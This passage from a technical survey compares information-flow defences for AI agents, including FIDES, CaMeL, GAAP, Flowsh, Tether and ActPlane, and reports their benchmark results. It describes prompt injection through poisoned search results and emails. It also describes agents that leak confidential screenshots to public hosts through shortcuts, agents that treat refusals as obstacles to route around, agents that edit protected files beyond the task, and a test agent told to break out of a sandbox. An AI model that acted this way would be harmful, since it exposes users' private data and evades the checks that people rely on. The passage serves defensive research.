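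When the model is almost certain of the next token, F is close to zero, and so is GIF. A model that copies a password with near certainty could therefore produce a low score for each token. The researchers' tests reduce this problem by comparing inputs with one another, but using a fixed threshold would be risky.

The tests measured whether GIF ranks the sensitive or planted tokens higher in runs that broke the policy than in runs that did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GIF scored 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt injection benchmarks when it could use its 50 highest-ranked tokens. It scored only 0.75 on AgentDAM, which tests whether browser agents disclose private data, so it was weakest on confidentiality, which matters most for shortcuts. An attention method modelled on RTBAS scored lower than GIF on all three benchmarks, with 0.57 on AgentDAM.

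Ranking passages by influence does not determine whether a flow is acceptable, so the complete system gives the most influential ones to a language model that allows or denies the call. This worked about as well as giving that model the whole transcript, and used less than half as many tokens on the injection benchmarks. But because a model makes the final decision, Denning's rule no longer guarantees it.

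GIF also needs access to a model's internal workings, which commercial providers do not usually give. In experiments, a small open model could stand in for one 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy, but the proof then applies to the small model and not to the larger model that acted.

### Auditing the log afterwards

Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint examines an agent's log after the agent has finished, without intervening while it works. It builds a graph of where data entered, which tools and stores the data passed through, and which sinks the agent used. It then checks each sink for evidence that a particular source affected it.

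NeuroTaint starts its search for content by adding a unique random code to source data, so that exact copies are easy to find. It next looks for shared wording, then compares meanings by turning both texts into lists of numbers and measuring how close these are. For long documents, it repeats the comparison on smaller pieces, since one planted sentence can go unnoticed among pages of ordinary text.

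If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint estimates whether the source changed the agent's decision. It replaces the source in the log with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. The answer is a prediction with a self-reported confidence level, so it's weaker evidence than running the agent again.

To test NeuroTaint, the researchers built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928 (F1 combines missed flows and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), against 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. It missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while the baseline missed 92 and raised 106.

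The gap probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. NeuroTaint's developers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that their system looks for. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, NeuroTaint and the baseline performed almost equally. The baseline also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, and the cause looks more like the setup than the method.

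The baseline's misses are doubtful for another reason. In one scenario, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its findings to an attacker's website. Cai and colleagues say the baseline cannot detect this because the planted text doesn't appear in what the agent sends. But the FIDES algorithm treats every call after the search as untrusted, whatever it contains, so a complete implementation would have refused the call that sends the findings. The baseline's false alarms are more informative, since a conservative tracker would be expected to flag harmless sessions.

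NeuroTaint could not have prevented PixelLeak, because it reads the log only after the screenshots are public. Its content checks also compare text, so they would be of little use when an agent uploads an image. It could still help a company identify which agents have been publishing internal data, and the audit takes only about a quarter of a second per run.

### Labels in memory and saved skills

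Agents increasingly keep notes and instructions between sessions, so labels must also persist between sessions to keep protecting the data. In one TaintBench scenario, an agent stores a confidential forecast that a project will bring in $84.6 million. A few days later, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and includes the figure. A tracker that discarded its labels after the first session would treat the note as new data.

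The remedy is to store the label with the data. NeuroTaint saves the label with the note and restores it when the agent retrieves the note. SPA, which Girrens and Wang designed for agents that persist across requests, joins a saved item's label with the label of the step that retrieves it. *Flowsh* (2026) keeps labels on files between sessions. The FIDES algorithm also labels whatever a tool writes, but in practice this works only if every notebook and database can store the label.

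One tool that drops labels is enough to undo the protection. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. If the agent sends the user a private message and then reads it back, the message comes back labeled public.

Saved skills need labels too. Suppose that after step 3, Ann's agent had saved a method of hosting screenshots publicly, as the software vendor's agents did in PixelLeak. The skill would have the label {Ann, Ben, Dana}, even though it contains only a procedure. If the agent tried to save it in a folder that Carl's agent also reads, the system would block it. That would slow the spread of a bad workaround, but only by accident, since the system would also block a useful skill. If Ann kept the skill for her own agent, every session that loaded it would start with the label {Ann, Ben, Dana},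 so the label creep from one afternoon would carry over into her later work.

Ann might reasonably mark the skill as public, because the procedure reveals no billing records. This would not reopen the leak as long as each new screenshot gets its own label. The agent would follow the skill, try to upload the image to a public repository and fail the check. But the trust label would give no warning about the skill, since nothing untrusted went into it.

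## Hiding data from the planner

Label creep begins when a tool result enters the model's context. Ann's agent, for example, could not post a harmless comment after it had read her calendar. One remedy is to let the agent use data without reading it. The planner, the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next, receives only a name for the data, and ordinary software puts the data into the tool call. The context label does not rise because the model has not read the data.

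### Willison's two-model pattern

Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as a defence against prompt injection and called it the Dual LLM pattern. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes it, a privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that data. The privileged model refers to the data only by variable names. It can ask for a summary of `#email_1`, receive the name `#summary_1` and send that on, without reading the email or the summary. An instruction planted in the email can therefore distort the summary but cannot cause a tool call.

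This separation controls what can influence the agent's actions, but labels are still needed to control who may receive a variable's contents.

### Variables in FIDES

FIDES combines the pattern with labels. Costa and colleagues describe a cycle that runs at every tool call:

1. A tool returns a result, with labels on its parts.
2. FIDES compares each label with the context label. If a part would raise the context label, FIDES stores it in a new variable, together with its label.
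3. The planner sees the remaining parts and the names of the variables. The context label stays the same.
4. The planner writes its next tool call and may give a variable's name as an input.
5. FIDES replaces the name with the stored data, checks the labels against the tool's policy and runs the call if it passes.

In Ann's session, FIDES would put both the screenshot and the calendar entries into variables. The context label would stay at {Ann, Ben, Carl, Dana}, and FIDES would allow the comment "All tests pass". FIDES hides only what it has to, so if the sender of an email is trusted but the body is not, the planner still sees the sender.

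The call and its inputs can now have different labels, which allows more precise policies. For example, a policy for sending messages can require that the planner chose the recipient in a trusted context but accept an untrusted message. A web page could then supply the text of a message but not its recipient.

The planner can also inspect a variable. The variable's contents then enter the context, and the context label rises as it would have without hiding.

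### Three emails and a colleague

Suppose Ann asks an agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to Ben. Outsiders can write to Ann, so the emails are untrusted. The policy lets the agent send a message only if the planner chose to do so in a trusted context.

| Planner | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Read the emails; write a summary; send it to Ben | Refused, because the planner has read untrusted text |
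| With variables | Store the emails in `#emails`; inspect `#emails`; write a summary; send it to Ben | Refused, for the same reason |
| With variables and a quarantined model | Store the emails in `#emails`; have the quarantined model summarise them into `#summary`; send `#summary` to Ben | Allowed |

Variables alone would have been enough if Ann had asked the agent to forward the emails unchanged. But a model has to read the emails to summarize them, and the quarantined model can do this without affecting the planner.

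An instruction in one of the emails could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which Ben would receive. A stricter policy could also require trusted message text, but that would block every summary of outside email. If the policy also checks readers, Ben must be allowed to read all three emails.

### Tasks that need no look at the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. Let D be the set of possible states of the user's data, and S(d) the set of action sequences that complete the task in state d. The task is data independent if

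⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

In words, at least one sequence appears in all the sets. Summarising three emails meets this condition, because the same steps work for any emails. Creating a calendar event if one of the emails contains a meeting request does not, because the right calls depend on what the emails contain. For a data-dependent task like this, the planner needs some information from the emails. It can inspect them and accept the higher label, or the quarantined model can return a small typed answer, such as yes or no, which a policy may allow the planner to see.

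The researchers classify 26 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring only that results be passed from one tool to another. Another 51 also need a quarantined model, and 20 are data dependent. Hiding data from the planner therefore suits most of the benchmark, but only just over half of the banking and Slack tasks.

A planner that cannot see the data sometimes guesses. In one test, the user asked about the price of a new year's gift. The planner could not read the transaction descriptions, so it chose the only payment dated 1 January, which was correct. In another, the agent was to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, and it did so after seeing a large amount, without reading what the payment was for. Labels cannot catch a bad guess like this, because no data has gone where it should not.

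### FIDES on AgentDojo

The table shows how many tasks an agent completed with policy checks on and no attacks, first when the planner read everything and then when FIDES hid untrusted results.

| Task suite | GPT-4o, no hiding | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, no hiding | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 37% | 59% | 48% | 65% |
| Travel | 73% | 41% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking | 38% | 53% | 38% | 56% |
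| Slack | 20% | 48% | 17% | 54% |

Averaged over the four suites, hiding data gained 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an early reasoning model. Results on travel tasks got worse. The policy already let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding could help little there, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. o1 made fewer such mistakes, so how much hiding hurts performance depends partly on the planner's ability.

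With GPT-4o and no policy checks, hiding data from the planner reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to 21. The remaining 21 succeeded because the planner could still inspect a poisoned variable and continue. Adding the policy checks stopped those as well.

In the tests, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, although its design also covers private data, which shortcuts can leak. The gains therefore do not show how many tasks an agent could complete without seeing confidential records.

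### Showing the planner the rules

FIDES does not tell its planner which calls the policy will refuse, so the planner may inspect a variable needlessly and lose the use of a tool it needs later. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Prudentia, which is built on FIDES. Prudentia puts each tool's policy in the tool's description and tells the planner its own context label. It also instructs the planner to call a planning tool before inspecting a variable, explaining why it needs to and listing the calls it intends to make afterwards.

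If the planner must read untrusted data, it can ask the user to endorse it, which means marking it as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a restricted tool. Endorsing the email takes one question instead of ten separate approvals. For private data, Prudentia requires the user to approve each call, because its designers thought the decision to release such data depends too much on the situation for blanket permission.

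Kolluri and colleagues also criticise how earlier work measured the cost of protection. It compared protected agents that could get no approvals with unprotected agents that in effect had approval for everything. Their own measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini and no approvals at all, the results were:

- 24.3% for an agent that has to ask before every consequential call
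- 35.5% for an agent with label checks but no hiding
- 50.1% for FIDES
- 59.1% for Prudentia

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark. FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. These counts leave out approvals in tasks that failed, so a real user would get more approval requests.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack with all four models tested. The tasks were easy to plan without seeing the data, though, since the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post.

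An agent that knows the rules and has a screenshot to publish could see in advance that a public upload would fail and look for a permitted alternative. It could also see which public tools have no rule against the upload, so gaps in the policy matter at least as much as before.

### Writing the whole program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), never shows the planner tool results. According to Girrens and Wang, the planner, a privileged model, turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs, and a quarantined model interprets untrusted results as the program runs. Each value carries "capabilities", which record where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, that tool's policy checks these records. A policy might require, for instance, that a payment address came from a trusted source.

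Such policies can express conditions that comparing two labels cannot. But they follow no uniform rule, so the protection depends on how well someone wrote the policy for each tool.

Unlike FIDES, CaMeL does not let the planner inspect a result and change its plan, which hurts performance on tasks where something unexpected comes up. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) cite a score of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require steps the original request does not mention. In their own runs on AgentDojo, CaMeL also completed fewer tasks than their system, GAAP, although the two systems used different models.

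SPA, by Girrens and Wang, also plans once for each request, but it checks the complete plan before running any of it. The plan uses six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. A verifier follows the labels through every branch and loop. If any tool call could break a policy, nothing runs, and the planner cannot revise the plan.

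An agent under FIDES can try another way after a refusal. SPA allows only one attempt, so an agent cannot find a shortcut by adjusting a forbidden plan until some version passes. But the agent also cannot correct a plan that failed for a trivial reason.

SPA also hides the results that an agent keeps between requests. Suppose an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. The planner receives a description of the stored result, such as its format and what it represents, but not the text, so it cannot read an instruction hidden in the invoice. The account number keeps its untrusted label, so a payment tool that requires trusted inputs will reject it even if the invoice is genuine.

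Refusals like this are common. With the small model gpt-5.4-nano and no attacks, SPA completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29% with them. In a version of the benchmark that splits each task over several requests, the figures were 62.5% and 35.3%. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.4% of runs even without the checks, so the checks prevented very few attacks in this test. Hiding the stored results lowered completion much less than the checks did. With the checks off, letting later planners read the stored values raised completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

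### GAAP and the user's private data

GAAP, from Stanley and colleagues, protects the private data of a personal assistant's user. It keeps items such as a date of birth or a passport number in a private database and gives the model only the names of those items. The user is also supposed to refer to private data by name, asking "Given my age, am I eligible to vote?" instead of stating the age.

The model writes a plan in a small language that has only tool calls and "if" instructions. In simplified form, a plan to send a file to Alice might be:

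```
1. file    = read_file("information.txt")
2. address = look_up("alice_email_address")
3. sent    = send_email(to=address, body=file)
```

GAAP labels the file with its path and the address with its name in the database. It carries these labels over to anything the plan derives from the file or address. Before step 3, it looks for a recorded decision on whether Alice may receive the contents of `information.txt`. If it finds none, it asks the user and stores the answer for later tasks.

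GAAP also logs what it has disclosed. If an airline received the user's passport number at check-in, GAAP labels a later confirmation from the airline as possibly containing that number. An agent that forwards the confirmation to a friend then needs permission to share the passport number too. Written descriptions of each tool can rule out some of these labels, for example by recording that a service never returns a password.

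Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets a plan send chosen results back to the model to get a new plan. The user must permit the model to see these results, and their labels then apply to every call in the new plan.

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of seven disclosure attacks succeeded on any of 20 tasks, whereas all seven succeeded against an unprotected agent on at least some tasks. GAAP completed two fewer of these tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn. For both benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results show how much planning in this way lowers performance but leave out the effect of refusals.

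Some failures happened because the planner wrote instructions before seeing the results. One plan told the quarantined model to find the latest email about resetting a password. The model picked an email from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used it without a check. Running the two public benchmarks also cost 2.9 times as much as with the unprotected agent, and tasks took 188 seconds on average instead of 28. Over 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when it did not save the answers.

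GAAP does not rely on trust labels, so it checks a disclosure the same way whether an attacker caused it or the agent made a poor choice. It therefore suits leaks through shortcuts better than defences that only keep untrusted text away from the planner. However, Stanley and colleagues designed it for assistants whose tools have well-defined inputs. They treat coding agents separately because the shell scripts these agents write as they go are harder to analyse. The PixelLeak agents worked from the command line.

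### Reading in a disposable branch

A quarantined model without tools can summarise a document, but it cannot follow a link or open a second file. In APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues, an agent can give that work to a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch, which receives the conversation so far and the parent's current label. The child can read files and call tools, and only its own label becomes more restricted. When it finishes, it can return nothing, a result that carries its label, or a short answer in a format the parent fixed beforehand.

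The child has to inherit the parent's label. Otherwise, an agent that had read confidential data could start a child with a clean label and have it publish the data. The child's calls also have to pass the same checks as the parent's, because discarding a branch doesn't undo the child's actions, such as sending an email.

Kravchenko and colleagues wrote 20 office scenarios, called Bench-Corp, in which an early step can block a later one. In one of them, the agent checks an employee's confidential record and then emails a routine update to the whole company. If the agent reads the record in its main context, it needs an exception to send the update. Having a child agent read the record instead avoids this.

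The researchers also used AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks that include attacks on agents. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each with an ordinary prompt and with one that encouraged shortcuts and obedience to planted instructions. APPA completed 87–91% of Bench-Corp runs and 64.2–76.7% of AgentThreatBench runs, depending on the model and prompt. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. On Bench-Corp, an "attack" includes any breach of a scenario's security rules, even without an attacker. In one scenario, the agent is asked to send a brief based on personnel and finance files to two executives, one of whom is not authorised to receive it.

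Branches mainly helped the agent finish its work. Without them, GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5%, and there were still no breaches.

Two FIDES configurations completed only 36–46% of Bench-Corp runs and had breaches in 26–35%. This is weak evidence against FIDES, because Kravchenko and colleagues chose the policies, which left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as those on exact recipients. On AgentThreatBench, one of the configurations completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek and the ordinary prompt (72.5% against 64.2%), with one successful attack in 120 runs. The 1,320 runs also repeat the same 44 tasks many times, so they test fewer situations than their number suggests.

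ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, uses a similar idea. A sub-agent can use tools, but it loses access to some of them as it reads restricted data. It returns a sealed result that the main agent can pass on without reading. In tests with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced.

Without any policy, all four models resisted all 105 Slack attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out because GPT-5.6 Luna followed no planted instructions in 160 unprotected runs. Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is now weak evidence that a defence works. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a complete takeover by replacing a sub-agent's task with the attacker's instructions. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also blocked legitimate work,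 reducing the number of tasks Opus 4.7 completed from 523 to 351 out of 735.

### Publishing an image the planner never saw

Suppose Ann's agent uses FIDES with hiding for private data. It takes the screenshot of the billing screen, and FIDES stores the image as `#screenshot_0` with the label {Ann, Ben, Dana}. A quarantined model can check whether the fix worked. The planner never sees the billing records, but it still knows that the reviewers want a picture, that its command for the pull request accepts only text, and that a public repository can host images. It can therefore write:

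```
upload(repository="public-screenshots", image=#screenshot_0)
```

FIDES replaces the name with the image. If the call runs, anyone on the internet can see the records, as in PixelLeak, even if the planner never read them.

As before, the readers rule would stop this upload, and a rule that checks only trust would allow it. In the FIDES tests on AgentDojo, the policy for posting a web page checked only trust. The policies for sending emails and chat messages checked readers, but allowed a forbidden recipient if the planner had chosen the call in a trusted context. Prudentia's tests used the same exception.

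Hiding data makes that exception apply more often. If an agent reads a stranger's bug report before it uploads the screenshot, its context is untrusted, so the policy would block the leak, but only because of the bug report. If the bug report is hidden in a variable, the context stays trusted and the policy allows the upload. A system that hides data therefore protects the screenshot only if it checks the image's readers set at the upload, even when the planner is trusted.

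## Watching what commands do and where data goes

The upload in the last example was easy to check because it specified a tool, an image and a repository. The PixelLeak agents typed commands into a shell instead. To apply the readers rule to a shell command, the software around the agent has to know which files the command reads, which servers it contacts and who can see the data once it arrives.

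### Why the text of a command is not enough

One shell command can start a script that starts other programs, any of which may open files or contact servers. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three commands. An agent uploads a status report to one of GitHub's servers, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and repeats the upload. The first and third commands are identical, so a filter that reads each command on its own has to treat them alike, even though only the third leaks the inventory.

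The third command would also look like a routine upload to a person asked to approve it. *Flowsh* cites Anthropic as reporting that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. A fixed sandbox can't distinguish the two uploads either, because they go to the same server.

### How Flowsh runs a command

Flowsh, which researchers mainly at Microsoft presented in November 2026, replaces the agent's shell tool. It makes no attempt to predict what a command will do. It runs the command, records what the command touches, and holds back the effects until they pass a check:

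1. The agent's software passes the command to Flowsh together with the context label. If the command uses variables of the kind FIDES creates, Flowsh adds their labels.
2. The command starts in a sandbox. It can use files, but it has no direct connection to the network or to other programs on the computer.
3. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records each file that the command opens for reading. This includes files opened by any program the command starts. Flowsh joins each file's label to the command's label.
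4. All network traffic passes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. Before it forwards a request, Flowsh pauses the command, catches up on the file records and checks whether data with the current label may go to that server. Flowsh also joins the server's own label before the command receives a reply.
5. The command writes its file changes to a temporary layer above the real files. When the command has finished, Flowsh checks its final label against every file it changed, then applies the changes or asks the user about them.
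6. The printed output and the changed files receive the final label. Flowsh stores file labels in the file system itself, so they survive a restart and apply in later sessions.

For a command c that opened files f₁ to fₘ and contacted servers e₁ to eₙ, the final label is

L(c) = L(context) ⊕ L(variables) ⊕ L(f₁) ⊕ … ⊕ L(fₘ) ⊕ L(e₁) ⊕ … ⊕ L(eₙ)

Flowsh treats files and requests differently because it can discard a file change but can't recall a request. A blocked request fails at once, and the command continues without it. The agent can then ask the user to permit that flow before running the command again. The permission covers one label, one server and one command. For file changes, the user accepts or rejects the whole set, because accepting only some of them may be worse than accepting none. For example, a command might rename a file and update a settings file that refers to it, and accepting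 only one of those changes would break the reference.

Flowsh applies the network check to every request, even those that only fetch a page, because "read-only" web access can still send data out. A 2026 incident with OpenAI agents showed this.

This method labels the billing screenshot automatically. If one command starts the billing application, loads the screen and saves an image, the image inherits the label of the database file that the application opened. The agent has to do all this in one command because when a command ends, Flowsh ends every program it started.

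The label is often stricter than necessary. Opening a file counts as reading all of it. Flowsh also ignores the order of reads and writes, so a file that the command wrote before it opened anything confidential still gets the confidential label. If the monitor loses a record, the command gets the most restrictive label.

### What the tests of Flowsh measured

The developers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 knowledge tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar, and on the 89 shell tasks of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. They ran each task three times. They also wrote 19 attack cases. Eleven try to overwrite a protected file that later runs code, and eight try to send private data to an attacker. Once the attacker's text reached the model, the test let the attacker choose everything the model wrote, so the model's own resistance to attacks could not improve the results.

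The evaluation compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and a simple form of IFC, called naive IFC. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard one follows Claude Code's settings, which protect certain files and permit a list of common servers. The strict one forbids all file changes and permits only servers that distribute software packages. Naive IFC tracks the agent's context but treats all shell output as untrusted and private, and it requires approval for every command.

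In the first setting, an ideal user answered approval requests and rejected every attack. The researchers added a request wherever a system could not guarantee that an action was safe.

| System | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
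| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Naive IFC | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

In the second setting nobody answered requests, so the two IFC systems blocked whatever they could not clear.

| System | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
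| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Naive IFC | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the lax sandbox on knowledge tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. These ratios exaggerate Flowsh's advantage, because the researchers made the lax sandbox ask for approval before every shell command, even read-only ones. Naive IFC on the knowledge tasks is probably a fairer comparison. Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals there, compared with 1.8 for naive IFC, and completed many more tasks. The Terminal-Bench figure is also weak evidence about confidentiality, since the researchers labelled that benchmark's files trusted and public.

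Flowsh mainly hinders tasks that mix untrusted and private data. Without approvals, it completed all 24 runs that lacked this mixture but only 6 of the 27 that had it. Fifteen of the 24 involved private data, and they succeeded partly because the tested policy let an agent in a trusted context send private data anywhere. None of the 19 attack cases covers an agent that leaks data by its own choice.

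When approvals were on, the first approval request in 39 of 45 attack runs concerned the attack itself, so the user had not yet grown tired of answering harmless ones. *Flowsh* leaves open whether real users would make better decisions if they were also told where data came from.

With Flowsh, each shell command took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens. Flowsh also failed 21 Terminal-Bench runs because the task needed a program to keep running in the background, as real development work often does.

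### Tether and a policy with proofs

Tether, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, also runs each command on a disposable layer of the file system and holds its network requests until they pass a check. It translates the operating system's record of the command into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. Tether tracks each program within a command separately, whereas Flowsh gives a single label to everything the command produces. When the agent copies the inventory over the status report, Tether changes the report's label but not the context label, because nothing from the inventory has reached the model.

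The rules are written in Lean, so Sistla and colleagues could prove properties of them. They proved that their 24-rule test policy keeps seven guarantees over any sequence of actions, including that data labelled secret reaches only local addresses. The proofs do not cover the translation from system records to actions, where a missed file access would make every later label wrong. The researchers looked for such gaps with random tests and with an agent told to break out. The agent broke out in 40% of attempts against an early version, which had overlooked second names for the same file, and in none against the third version.

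On recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews each proposed command, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave Auto Mode Tether's policy in writing, it wrongly blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer harmful ones (89.2%). It also missed attacks inside scripts.

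Tether's perfect score covers only the runs that the researchers count as within scope. They exclude the 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other that require a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted code change is malicious. They also refined the policy against runs from the same benchmarks, so it might do worse on new runs.

The false alarms are relevant to shortcuts. In 50 of the 74, the agent edited a protected system file although the task did not call for it, and in 7 it contacted a server that the task did not mention, all without an attacker involved. Sistla and colleagues count these as errors because the runs were harmless, but they say Tether was right to flag them. Another 17 came from reads of protected files, for example when an agent searched the whole disk and so opened files it was not looking for.

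### ActPlane and rules that the agent writes

Most projects write their rules for agents in ordinary language. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the agent instruction files in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. A computer could observe compliance with 83% of them, but about three quarters of those depended on knowledge of the project or the task. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" does not name the command that runs the tests.

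ActPlane has the agent turn such rules into precise ones, which the kernel enforces. One rule in the study is that data from `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, must not reach the network. A program that opens this file gets a label, which passes to the programs it starts and the files it writes. The kernel blocks labeled programs from connecting to outside servers. The agent can add rules for itself but can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

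The researchers tested 38 rules with 190 recorded runs. In the violations, the agent broke a rule directly, a script broke it, or a harmless-looking command set off the forbidden action. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of runs, compared with 48.9% for a version of FIDES that checked only tool calls. The FIDES version caught almost none of the violations set off by harmless-looking commands. ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations, and most of its errors came from rules that the agent had translated too narrowly or too broadly. ActPlane slowed agent work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

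When ActPlane gave the agent the rule it had broken and a way to comply, the agent complied after 97.7% of the detected violations, compared with 31.4% when the same kernel checks gave only a generic refusal. An agent that sees only "permission denied" may treat the refusal as a technical obstacle and look for a shortcut around it.

In PixelLeak, however, the agents would have had to write the rule themselves. The agent in Glow's laboratory mentioned privacy only as the reason why images would not load, so it would probably not have written a rule against using a public host. An administrator would have had to load that rule in advance and choose its strength carefully, because ActPlane's "block" stops an operation before it happens, while its "kill" ends the program afterwards, when a request may already have been sent.

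### Browser agents

A browser agent clicks and types instead of running commands, and the effects are just as hard to predict. A click may open a page or delete an account. One page can also mix the site owner's text, strangers' reviews and the user's private messages. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore ask website owners to label the parts of their pages. On a shop's page, the owner would label the product name as trusted and public, a review as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES hides the review and the card number in variables, as FIDES would.

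The user keeps a list of trusted sites. Clicks and submitted forms on those sites may act through the user's account, so they need approval if untrusted data could have influenced them. For other sites, SPIDES mainly checks whether the site is allowed to receive the data.

The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Across five models, SPIDES completed 67.1–86.1% of the tasks and stopped every attack. SOPGuard, an earlier system that prompts for approval when data crosses between sites, let through 53.2–73.2% of the attacks. SPIDES needed more approvals per completed task, 1.84 compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

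Zverev and colleagues compare the marks to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But a missing mark has no visible effect, and SPIDES treats unmarked content on a trusted site as trusted and public. If the owner forgets to mark a page of private messages, the agent may copy them anywhere. The tests also left out the browser's file-upload tool, which an agent would need to attach a screenshot to a pull request as a person does.

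### One label for all of github.com

SPIDES lists websites as readers, so it cannot distinguish between recipients on the same site, as Zverev and colleagues acknowledge. The shell monitors have the same weakness because Flowsh labels a server as a whole, and Tether and ActPlane identify network destinations by address. GitHub, for example, puts private and public repositories behind the same addresses.

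Ann's company could configure Flowsh in two ways. If it allows only public data to go to github.com, Flowsh blocks the upload to a public repository, but it also blocks Ann's agent from pushing code to the company's private repository, or asks her every time. Once the agent has read private code, even fetching a colleague's latest changes triggers a question, because Flowsh counts every request as a possible release of data. If the company allows its own data to go to github.com, Flowsh permits both routine work and the leak. With the exception for trusted contexts switched on, as in the tests, the leak could go through under either setting.

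Asking for approval doesn't solve this, because the request identifies the label and the server, which are the same for an ordinary push and for the leak. Ann would have to spot the difference in the command itself. Flowsh also couldn't distinguish these from GitHub's own remedy, which is to attach the image to the private pull request from the command line.

The shared address can also cause incoming data to be mislabeled. Under the tested settings, anything a command fetches from github.com counts as public, so a private project that the agent downloads through the shell would start out labeled public. If the company marked github.com as private instead, every open-source library fetched from there would be labeled private too.

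*Flowsh* suggests finer labels, based on the full web address, the login used for the request, or information from the server. The proxy can already read the contents of ordinary web requests, so it could often find the repository's name. If the agent pushes code over SSH, another common kind of encrypted connection, the proxy can read only the server and port number. Labels based on logins would not have separated the uploads in PixelLeak, because the agents used the developer's login for everything. A login limited to the one private repository would have helped, because the agent could not have used it to create a second repository.

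### Looking up the readers

A repository's name is useful only if the checker can find out who has access. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, which looks up a channel's current members before the agent posts, computes

missing = readers of the destination − readers allowed by the data's label

Any missing reader triggers a question to the user. The lookup may use only tools that read from a closed system, so that the check itself doesn't send data to an outsider.

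The same calculation would work for GitHub. Ann's screenshot still has the readers set {Ann, Ben, Dana}. The table leaves out the sample policy's exception for trusted contexts. That exception would approve every row.

| Destination | Readers at the time of upload | Missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request in the company's private repository | Ann, Ben, Carl, Dana | Carl | Ask, naming Carl |
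| New private repository in Ann's account | Ann | Nobody | Allow |
| New public repository in Ann's account | Everyone | Everyone except Ann, Ben and Dana | Ask or refuse |

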